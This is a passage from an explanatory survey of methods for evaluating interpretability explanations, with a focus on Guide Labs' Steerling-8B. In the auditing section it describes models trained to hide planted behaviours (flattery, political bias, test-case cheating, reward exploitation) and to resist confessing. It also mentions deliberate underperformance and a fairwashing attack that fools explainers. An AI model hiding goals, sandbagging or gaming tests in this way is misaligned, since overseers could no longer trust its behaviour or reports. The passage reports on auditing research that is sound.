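*FIND* (2023), which is closer to the naming problem, supplies functions whose behaviour its designers already know. An automated interpreter tries inputs such as "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", looks at the outputs, and writes a description, which the designers can compare with what the function actually does. *FIND* concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to do even high-level interpretability work reliably on their own. This may no longer be true, because language models have improved greatly since 2023, but the test is still a good one for any model that writes or grades concept names.

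*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) compares methods for finding known causal variables, which are quantities that a task should require, such as the carried digit in addition. Its results support attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output, but are less favourable to SAEs as a way of isolating the known variables.

Success on planted answers doesn't automatically carry over to ordinary models. In an easier version of the artificial test, where every direction was equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, but on Gemma-2-2B the same type had no comparable advantage over its own random baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a more general reason for caution, which is that ordinary networks often contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour, so incompatible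 explanations can all pass a test. A planted network usually has one right answer, which makes it a fairly easy test, so a method that fails it has a serious problem.

Guide Labs could still run a planted test on one of its small models. It could add an invented word to the training text, only in passages about infant feeding. When the model later wrote that word, "Infant feeding nutrition" should be near the top of the list of concepts. If it weren't, the display would be missing a dependence that Guide Labs had planted.

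### Controls for the 96.2%

Steerling-8B's detection AUC needs two negative controls. One trains the same concept head, which turns the network's activity into concept scores, on an untrained network. Guide Labs would give the 32 layers below the head random weights of the same size as the trained ones, freeze them, and train only the head, with the same text, labels and scoring rule as before.

The control's AUC could be quite high. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, and an untrained network also passes on information about which words are in the text. Suppose the control scored 0.93. The share of pairs in the wrong order would then be 7% for the untrained network and 3.8% for Steerling. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a formula that suits this comparison:

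error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control)

Here the reduction in error is 1 − 0.038/0.07, or 46%. If the control scored only 0.60, the reduction would be 90%, and the 96.2% would be much better evidence that training had taught the network to recognise the concepts. A small reduction would mean that detection didn't require much understanding. Steerling's detection could still be correct, since recognising infant feeding from the word "breastfeeding" is legitimate.

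The other control uses permuted labels. The version that takes the least compute keeps Steerling's scores and shuffles each concept's labels among the validation chunks. If Guide Labs averaged one AUC per concept, the result should be about 0.5. If it pooled the scores, the result could stay well above 0.5, as with the base-rate predictor, and would be a floor for the 96.2%. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* repeats its shuffle 10 times and averages the results, which would also be sensible here.

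A stricter version shuffles labels only among chunks of the same kind and trains a new head on the shuffled labels. Suppose half the validation text is web pages and the other half is code and mathematics, and infant feeding comes up only on web pages. A head that could only recognise web pages would get an AUC of 0.75 for "Infant feeding nutrition". It would get the same 0.75 after the labels were shuffled within web pages, so subtracting the control's AUC would remove the advantage it gets from recognising web pages.

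*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by learning only position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, which showed that they had learned more than position.

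Neither kind of shuffle shows whether the head could learn any arbitrary category equally well. To test this, Guide Labs would need something like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. It could invent thousands of concepts, each about as common as one of the real ones. One might be present whenever a chunk contains "cobalt", "saddle" or "marzipan". The head could learn these from the words alone. If it reached an AUC of 0.95 on them, then 0.962 on the real concepts would be weak evidence that the network organises text by the named categories.

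Guide Labs does not appear to have published a control with an untrained network or one with permuted labels. Its release post reports the 96.2% without a comparison figure. The technical paper lists seven trials of the pretraining recipe, which vary, for example, the masking schedule, the residual and teacher forcing, but none of them is such a control.

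## Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

If Guide Labs ran these controls and Steerling-8B's AUC was far above both, the company would know that its concept scores reflect something the network learned, but not whether they help anyone. Some researchers think usefulness to people matters most, and that an explanation is good if people do a task better with it than without it.

### Three levels of evaluation

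*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the usual starting point for this view, argues that people need explanations when they can't fully specify in advance what they want from a system. They don't need explanations from software that sorts letters by postal code. But nobody can list every way a self-driving car might fail, or completely define a fair loan decision, so people have to look at the reasons for these systems' decisions as well as the results.

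Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a score that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.

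Each level is cheaper than the one above it but tests usefulness less directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or score. Most of the scores for Steerling, including the 96.2% AUC, are functionally grounded, and Guide Labs doesn't appear to have tested whether its display is more useful when the scores are higher. In the blind study of concept names, people rated the names but didn't use them for anything.

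### Predicting what the model will do

The most common human-grounded test is a simulation study, in which people predict a model's output with and without explanations, and the score is the difference in their accuracy. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict what the model would do if the input changed. Simulation studies are close to the formal measures of informativeness, but they use real people's predictions.

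In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour, predicted its output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer themselves.

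The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that matter most near one input, and Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. A prototype explanation gives a similar known example, and a decision-boundary explanation shows which edits would flip the prediction. The fifth combines the other four.

Without explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, give or take 8.8, but by only 1 point on reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. No other gain was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouping the same answers by type of data and then by type of test, so about one would look significant by chance even if explanations had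 no effect. Students also always made their predictions without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the gains.

A true explanation may not help people predict a model's output. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the model's rating after an edit that, among other changes, replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the edited one. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

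The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Those ratings didn't predict whether the students answered correctly, although the study was too small to rule out a modest link. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve the students' accuracy.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a larger group and tested each person under only one condition, which removes the practice problem. Its main results come from 723 people who passed the screening, out of 1,150 recruited online. Participants saw images with the classifier's decisions, usually with a map shading the pixels that mattered, and then predicted its decisions on new images without maps. In the three tasks, one classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, another told two plant families apart by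 their leaves, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

One control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but were unrelated to the classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over three rounds of testing for some of the conditions.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
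| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on huskies is large, and the control group's result makes it unlikely that people simply paid more attention when they had a map. But none of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the ears are shaded on both kinds of fox, the user still doesn't know which ear shape the classifier associates with which fox.

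Named concepts might do better here, because people given a name like "pointed ears" know what to look for. However, Colin and colleagues also describe an earlier study, using artificial images, in which concept-based explanations didn't help people identify the features behind a model's decisions.

They also compared usefulness with a common measure of faithfulness, which is how far the classifier's score falls when someone removes the pixels that a map ranks highest. Methods that scored well on faithfulness were no more useful, and possibly slightly less so. A developer who improves a method's faithfulness score therefore can't assume that users benefit.

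These studies used small classifiers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a language model's own written explanations help people predict its answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted how the robot would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second might replace "car" with "sports car". The human part of the study used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups, and explanations from GPT-4. People predicted the answers more accurately when they could read the explanation.

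Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Some of the gain may simply come from the models guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of follow-up, which is worse than a coin toss. The study measures separately how often a model guessed and how often its guesses were right, so unanswered questions presumably counted as wrong.

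### Finding a flaw nobody has mentioned

People often want explanations so that they can catch a model relying on something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help with this by planting misleading cues in the training data. (Adebayo later helped to develop Steerling.) For instance, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who hadn't reached puberty, so a model trained to estimate bone age could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as flawed if adding a cue to other images changed its prediction to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

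Adebayo and colleagues asked two hundred people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some with a planted cue and some without, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each for use. Half the groups were warned about possible cues. Among people without a warning, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject a flawed model. That is fair, since 3 is the middle of the scale, though the ratings did move in the right direction.

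Among people who had a warning, only those who used TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier's output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it works best for someone who already suspects the right concept. Shaded maps often highlighted the planted cue even when the model ignored it, which could lead a user to reject a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for unknown cues and argues that some explanations of this kind may reveal them after all. Both results could be right, because an explanation can contain evidence of a flaw that people fail to notice.

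Unlike TCAV, Steerling doesn't require users to supply the concepts, because it scores every passage on all 33,732 concepts in its library. That should help with a cue that the library names. The display would miss any other cue unless that cue appeared among the discovered concepts.

### Auditing tests

An auditing test applies the same idea to language models. Researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 test run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams of people found a model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. However, four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

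Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing.

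The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made 10 guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if a second language model judged any of them correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
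| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. One of them exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The tool had the model write messages as a user, and in these messages the user claimed to work at Anthropic, a clue the investigator followed up. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model, while none of the tools that use internal activity helped.

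Those internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped with particular behaviours. With an SAE, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

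An accurate feature name can fail to help an investigator if it describes the topic without indicating what is wrong. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator kept asking general questions about code and never tested whether the model wrote answers that worked only for the given test cases.

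The three best tools had a second language model that wrote varied prompts, and without it the same techniques scored no better than chat, so the comparison isn't purely between tools that use the internals and tools that don't. Ten guesses will sometimes include a common fault, such as flattery, by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap from this kind of help may narrow as investigators improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of SAE features.

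There is some evidence in the other direction. In a separate 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, people without access to the models' internals couldn't reliably identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Guide Labs' test of diagnosis and suppression

Guide Labs claims that Steerling lets a user diagnose a bad output from its concepts, change those concepts and check the result. The company's *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests part of this, using prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm from WildGuard, a safety dataset. It reports that 80% of the prompts produced harmful answers from the base model and 29% did so when Guide Labs controlled the concepts. It also reports that concept control did better than fine-tuning another base model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrective examples.

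This is encouraging for a base model with no safety training, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. Guide Labs used two techniques. The first suppressed concepts that were active during a harmful answer, which depends on finding the right ones. The second copied the concept pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto the harmful prompt, which made the model refuse without anyone needing to know which concepts caused the harm. The post doesn't separate the effects of the two techniques, and the refusals it shows come from the second.

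A system that answered every prompt with "I cannot help with that" would reduce the harmful rate to 0%. The test therefore also needs harmless prompts, such as a question about how to store fireworks safely, but the post doesn't report any. It also doesn't state how many prompts the company used or who judged the answers.

The baseline is also a different model from Steerling. Guide Labs could instead have used Steerling itself as the baseline, either fine-tuned on the same 10,000 examples or with a simple filter in front of it. To test the diagnosis, Guide Labs could suppress an equal number of active concepts chosen at random. If that cut harmful answers from 80% to 75%, while suppressing the diagnosed concepts cut them to 40%, the diagnosis would account for 35 percentage points of the reduction. Guide Labs could also suppress the concepts that the annotation model assigns from the text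 alone, which would show how much looking inside Steerling adds.

The diagnosis also includes a search for similar training documents. The post describes the results as "specific training influences", but similarity doesn't establish influence. For an answer about proof by contradiction, one of the retrieved passages explains disproof by counterexample, which is a different method. To show that a document influenced an answer, Guide Labs would have to train a model without that document (or estimate the effect of doing so) and see whether the answer changed.

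An auditing test would be better evidence for the whole loop. Guide Labs could plant a flaw in several copies of Steerling and give investigators either chat alone, chat with the concept display, or chat with the display's concept names shuffled. If investigators with the real display did better than both other groups, the names would have helped them find something they didn't already know.

### Objections to judging by usefulness

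A false explanation can still help people predict a model's decisions. In the earlier example, a bank's model penalises applications sent after midnight, but the explanation labels this "financial stress". If the applicant's finances and the time of day point to the same decision in 90 of 100 test cases, a loan officer who believes the label predicts those 90 correctly. If she would have got 60 right without it, the false label raises her score by 30 points.

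People can predict a model accurately from an unfaithful explanation if the test cases are easy. This is a problem for Pinto and Paquette's argument in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that forward simulation measures faithfulness very directly because accurate predictions require a faithful explanation. The remedy is to include more cases where the true and false explanations lead to different predictions, like the nurse who applies at 2 a.m. If half of the cases were like hers, the loan officer would get only 50% right and the label would look harmful. But designing such cases requires some idea of what the true explanation might be.

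Pinto and Paquette describe a disagreement about whether an explanation that is only roughly faithful is good enough. That probably depends on the use. An explanation that predicts 90% of a model's decisions may be enough for a bank planning its staffing, but not for a customer who wants to contest a refusal.

Another objection is that the score depends on the user's skill as well as the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, the same explanations seemed twice as valuable with the weaker judge. The usual reply is to test the explanations being compared on similar groups of users, as Colin and colleagues did, and to describe those users alongside the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend including explanations written by people as a baseline. If users do badly even with those, the task or the users may be the problem.

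Testing explanations on people can be inexpensive when the task is simple. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Doctors and safety engineers would cost far more, so researchers often use a language model in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this with a simulator of the same design as the model being explained, and cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with human judgments of usefulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. A simulator might predict the answer from the question alone because it has learned much the same things as the model. An explanation could then be scored as useless even though a person would have learned a lot from it.

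The hardest objection to answer is that success on one task may not carry over to another. LIME helped with census records but not film reviews, and Grad-CAM helped with huskies but not foxes. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose building a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, then looking for patterns that predict which methods will suit a new task. They admit this would be expensive, since every cell needs its own study. Until someone fills in enough of the table, a developer can reasonably claim that an explanation helps a certain kind of user with a certain task, but not that it is useful in general.

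## Why there is no accepted standard

Researchers don't agree on how to score each cell of Doshi-Velez and Kim's table, although they have many scores to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They excluded measures that need human participants.

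The surveys also disagree about which qualities to measure. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the measures by seven desirable properties, including fidelity to the model and brevity. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use 12 properties in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three evaluated the method only with a few examples that looked convincing, and only one in five tested it on users.

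Those papers are older than today's language models, and practice has improved since. All 20 studies in Feldhus and Kopf's table of ways to evaluate concept descriptions used some systematic measure. But they used 16 kinds of measure between them, and only correlation with a simulator's predictions appears in more than four studies, so many of their results can't be compared.

### Nobody has the answer key

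Unlike the problems in a maths benchmark, explanations of neural networks usually have no known right answers to check them against, as Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. Even if researchers build a dataset and know which features should matter, the model may have learned to use others.

An odd-looking explanation is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo of a bird on a branch, but the map that explains its decision shades the branch. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relies on branches. A map that shades the bird is ambiguous too, because a faulty method could produce it even if the classifier relies on branches.

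Researchers can get an answer key by planting the answer, or by choosing a model simple enough to read. But they still have to decide what counts as correct. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score of

0.7 × missed payments + 0.3 × overdrafts

and an applicant has no missed payments and 10 overdrafts. If importance means the weight, missed payments matter more. If it means the amount added to this applicant's score, missed payments add nothing and overdrafts add 3 points, which is the whole score.

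Benchmarks often treat the model's weights as the right explanation for every applicant. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that an explanation of one decision should depend on the case. In this example everyone can see exactly how the model works, and the disagreement is about what "important" means. So better access to models' internals won't be enough to establish the right explanations.

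Steerling-8B has the same problem, since the ordinary and contrastive rankings of its concepts can put different ones first.

### Different people need different explanations

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to develop diabetes. The patient wants to know what she could change, an engineer wants to know whether the model has learned some quirk of the hospital's records, and a regulator wants to know whether it treats men and women alike across thousands of patients. The explanation "Your weight raised your risk score" may help the patient, but it doesn't help the regulator much.

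Nauta and colleagues suggest that the best measure could depend on the application, the data, the user's background knowledge and the question. Good qualities can also conflict, because an explanation faithful to a complicated model may be too complicated for a patient to follow.

Users' different needs only partly explain why there is no accepted standard. Doctors can describe a blood test by its sensitivity and specificity whether they use it to screen healthy people or to confirm a diagnosis, though they may want different cut-offs for the two jobs. A patient, an engineer and a regulator all need an explanation that is at least roughly true of the model. Their different needs justify different thresholds, and extra measures for things like readability, but they don't explain why researchers have so many competing measures of faithfulness.

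### Explanations conflict, and so do their scores

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

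The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Suppose one explanation's top three features are income, debts and age, and another's are debts, income and postcode. Their feature agreement is 2/3 because they share two of the three features. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

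Krishna and colleagues used these measures to compare six explanation methods. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between two methods that score single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

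Some of this disagreement arises because the methods correctly measure different things. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a feature. For the bank's formula, it gives 0.7 and 0.3. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value and gives 0 and 3.

The results on tabular data fit this explanation. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, and both take the size of the feature into account. The two pairs disagreed with each other. This is a problem in practice because software tends to show all four sets of numbers as "importance".

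Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Scoring explanations may not show which method is best, because two measures of the same quality can rank the methods differently. Hedström and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits pasted onto photos, explained its decisions with three methods, and scored the explanations with two measures of faithfulness. Pixel-Flipping alters pixels in order of importance and tracks how the network's output changes. Faithfulness Correlation alters random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with more total importance affect the output more. The plain gradient, one of the three methods, ranked first on one measure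 and last on the other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and letting the developer control the amount of disagreement. This might produce models that really are simpler to explain, since Krishna and colleagues found signs that disagreement grows with a model's complexity. But two methods can agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right once a developer has trained the model to produce it.

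### Testing the measures

Hedström and colleagues were surprised by how little work had been done to check the measures themselves. There are no known correct explanations to check a measure against, so their framework, MetaQuantus, tests how the measure responds to noise. Its scores should change little when the noise is too slight to change the model's prediction, and clearly when the noise does change it.

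The researchers add noise to the images in one test and to the model's weights in another. With slight noise, they check whether the measure's values stay about the same and whether it ranks the explanation methods in the same order. With strong noise, they check whether the values change and whether they get worse. Each check gives a number between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the average of the four.

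The table below shows four of the ten measures tested on ImageNet. The overall score covers both kinds of noise, and the last two columns cover only noise in the images.

| Measure | What it examines | Overall | Same ranking after slight noise | Worse values after strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | Effect of altering pixels in order of importance | 0.698 | 0.707 | 0.574 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights do | 0.697 | 0.967 | 0.720 |
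| Pointing Game | Whether the most important pixel lies on the object | 0.537 | 0.903 | 0.196 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether importance matches the effect of altering random sets of pixels | 0.480 | 0.342 | 0.470 |

Faithfulness Correlation's score of 0.342 under slight noise is little better than chance, because the ImageNet test ranked only three explanation methods, and a random new order would leave each one in its old position a third of the time. In the Pointing Game, if the object fills most of the picture, the most important pixel will probably lie on it whatever the explanation method does, so the score barely changes even when strong noise disrupts the model.

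The highest score among the ten measures was 0.698 out of 1, but part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. One of its four checks is the average p-value from a statistical test of whether slight noise changed the measure's values. If the noise has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A measure that did perfectly on the other three checks would then score about 0.875 overall, so 0.698 is better than it first appears.

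A high score also doesn't show that a measure captures explanation quality, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a "measure" that ignores the explanation and returns the model's confidence in its original answer would probably score well, because slight noise would barely change that confidence and strong noise would lower it.

MetaQuantus covers only image classifiers and maps of important pixels. Later researchers have tested other measures, as in the work on the 18 scores for concept names and the random-network controls for sparse autoencoders. A lack of testing is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for having no standard. But these tests apply to different kinds of explanation, so they haven't yet produced a measure the whole field could adopt.

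### Developers choose their own measures

Guide Labs' measure of concept contribution works only on a model with a concept module. Most language models have none, so no one can use it to compare Steerling with them. Such a measure is reasonable for an engineering check, since a new design often needs new tests and there is no accepted standard that Guide Labs could have used instead.

Researchers who can choose their own measures can easily make a method look good. Those who propose a new score often publish the comparison in which it does best, as RORA's developers did. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that many measures also have adjustable settings that few people have studied carefully. One such setting is the colour that replaces a deleted pixel. Hedström and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing it from random values to black could change the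 ranking of explanation methods.

Selective reporting can noticeably raise a method's published score even when the measure stays the same. Suppose the score varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 0.05. A developer who tries 10 settings and reports the best will publish a score that is, on average, about 0.08 above the typical one. This can happen without cheating, because the developer may sincerely conclude that the best-scoring setting is the right one. Choosing the settings before seeing any results would prevent the problem, as would publishing the full range of scores.

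### AXE: scoring an explanation without the right answer

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which tries to do without an answer key. It applies to explanations that rank the features in a table of data, and to models that give yes-or-no decisions. For a loan model, it works like this:

1. Take one application and the explanation of the model's decision on it. Keep the *n* features that the explanation ranks as most important.
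2. Find the *k* applications that are most similar on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Look up the model's decisions on those *k* applications and use the majority as a guess at its decision on this one.
4. Repeat this for every application. The score is the share of guesses that match the model's real decisions.

An important feature should separate the applicants a model refuses from those it approves. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and the explanation names missed payments. If the model also refused the five applicants with the most similar payment records, we would guess that it refused this one too, which is right. If the explanation had named height instead, the model might have approved three of the five applicants closest in height, and a guess based on the majority would be wrong.

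AXE uses only real records, whereas LIME and SHAP query the model on made-up inputs, as do some popular measures of faithfulness. One such measure, PGI, alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how much the model's output changes. Another, PGU, alters the lowest-ranked features instead, which should have little effect.

LIME and SHAP test a model on made-up inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In an attack that Slack and colleagues devised, a model decides by race or gender on real records but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks made up. LIME or SHAP then attributes the decision to the harmless feature.

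To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack in 10 cases, using one dataset on credit and two on criminal justice. They wrote true explanations, which named the protected feature, and false ones, which named a foil, and compared their scores. The true explanation scored higher in all 10 cases on AXE, in seven on PGI and in three on PGU. In one credit case, the foil scored 0.148 on PGI and the true explanation 0.032, while on AXE they scored 0.68 and 1.00.

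A measure succeeded if it simply scored the true explanation better than the foils. If the true explanation must also score better than the average explanation that names some other feature, AXE still succeeds in all 10 cases, but PGI succeeds in only four. This is good evidence that AXE resists an attack that can fool the other two measures.

However, AXE assumes that a feature which predicts the model's decisions is a feature the model uses. In the earlier example, one bank model penalises missed payments and the other penalises overdrafts, but the two always occur together in the old records. AXE uses only the records, the decisions and the explanations. The records and decisions are the same for both models, so AXE would give "missed payments" and "overdraft" the same high score for either model, although each explanation is false for one of them.

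The fairwashing test didn't include a case this hard. The foils' AXE scores were between 0.68 and 0.77, so the foils predicted the decisions much less well than race or gender did. A harmless-looking feature that closely tracked race would have been a harder test.

A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argues that AXE can help people choose between models with similar predictions. That can work only if the models' decisions differ on some of the records. The researchers hold that models which use the same reasoning on realistic data should get the same explanation, even if they behave differently on unrealistic inputs. This makes sense for the fake records in the attack, but it is harder to accept for a real applicant with an overdraft and no missed payments, who may not resemble anyone in the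 old records.

AXE also ignores direction, because it picks the features with the largest importance whether they count for or against the decision. So the two explanations of the loan refusal that disagreed about the bankruptcy could get the same score. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 19 considered the direction of a feature's effect critical.

A smaller problem is that the AXE algorithm, as printed, includes each record among its own possible neighbours. With *k* = 1, a record could match itself, which would guarantee a correct guess, so anyone who uses AXE should exclude each record from its own neighbours.

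### Several measures, or a list of virtues

Nauta and colleagues recommend using several measures instead of a single score. Their 12 properties include correctness (faithfulness to the model), compactness and contrastivity. Additional measures could catch problems that AXE misses. For instance, a test could reverse the direction of each feature and check whether the score falls.

But a battery doesn't determine which explanation is best overall. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for compactness, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If correctness counts double, A wins by 0.73 to 0.67. An auditor might reasonably count correctness double, while a phone app designer might reasonably weight the two equally. Publishing all the scores lets readers choose their own weighting and makes it harder for a developer to report only the flattering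 ones.

Nauta and colleagues see promise in training models to score well on measures of explanation quality. This might well improve the explanations, but judging them by the same measures would then be circular.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on four accounts from the philosophy of science of what makes an explanation good, and turns them into a list of explanatory virtues for research on models' internals. They include simplicity and unification, meaning that one explanation covers many cases. Unlike most scores, these virtues apply to a set of explanations as a whole. For example, 33,732 accurate names could each pass a detection test and still leave a reader without a general account of how the model works.

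The list is less useful as a standard because the virtues can conflict and some have no agreed measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that simplicity still needs a clear definition.

Some researchers consider compact proofs a promising approach. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum level of accuracy without checking every possible input. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both. Researchers can therefore score an explanation without already knowing the correct one, and a valid proof can't depend on a false explanation. But such proofs are very hard to construct for large networks, so they are unlikely to provide a score for a model like Steerling soon.

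Feldhus and Kopf would like a standard benchmark for concept descriptions, with a set of model components and agreed "gold" descriptions for them. That would at least let researchers compare methods on the same material. But the gold descriptions would need their own evidence, because experts can agree on a description that is wrong.

### What official documents ask for

Official bodies have published requirements and guidance, but none of the main documents sets a score that an explanation must reach.

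The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and these explanations should be understandable to the intended users and correctly reflect how the system reached the outputs. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The principles usefully separate understandable explanations from accurate ones, but they set no required metric or pass mark.

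ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes approaches to explainability and relates them to the aims of different groups over a system's life. It offers guidance, and its published scope mentions no minimum score.

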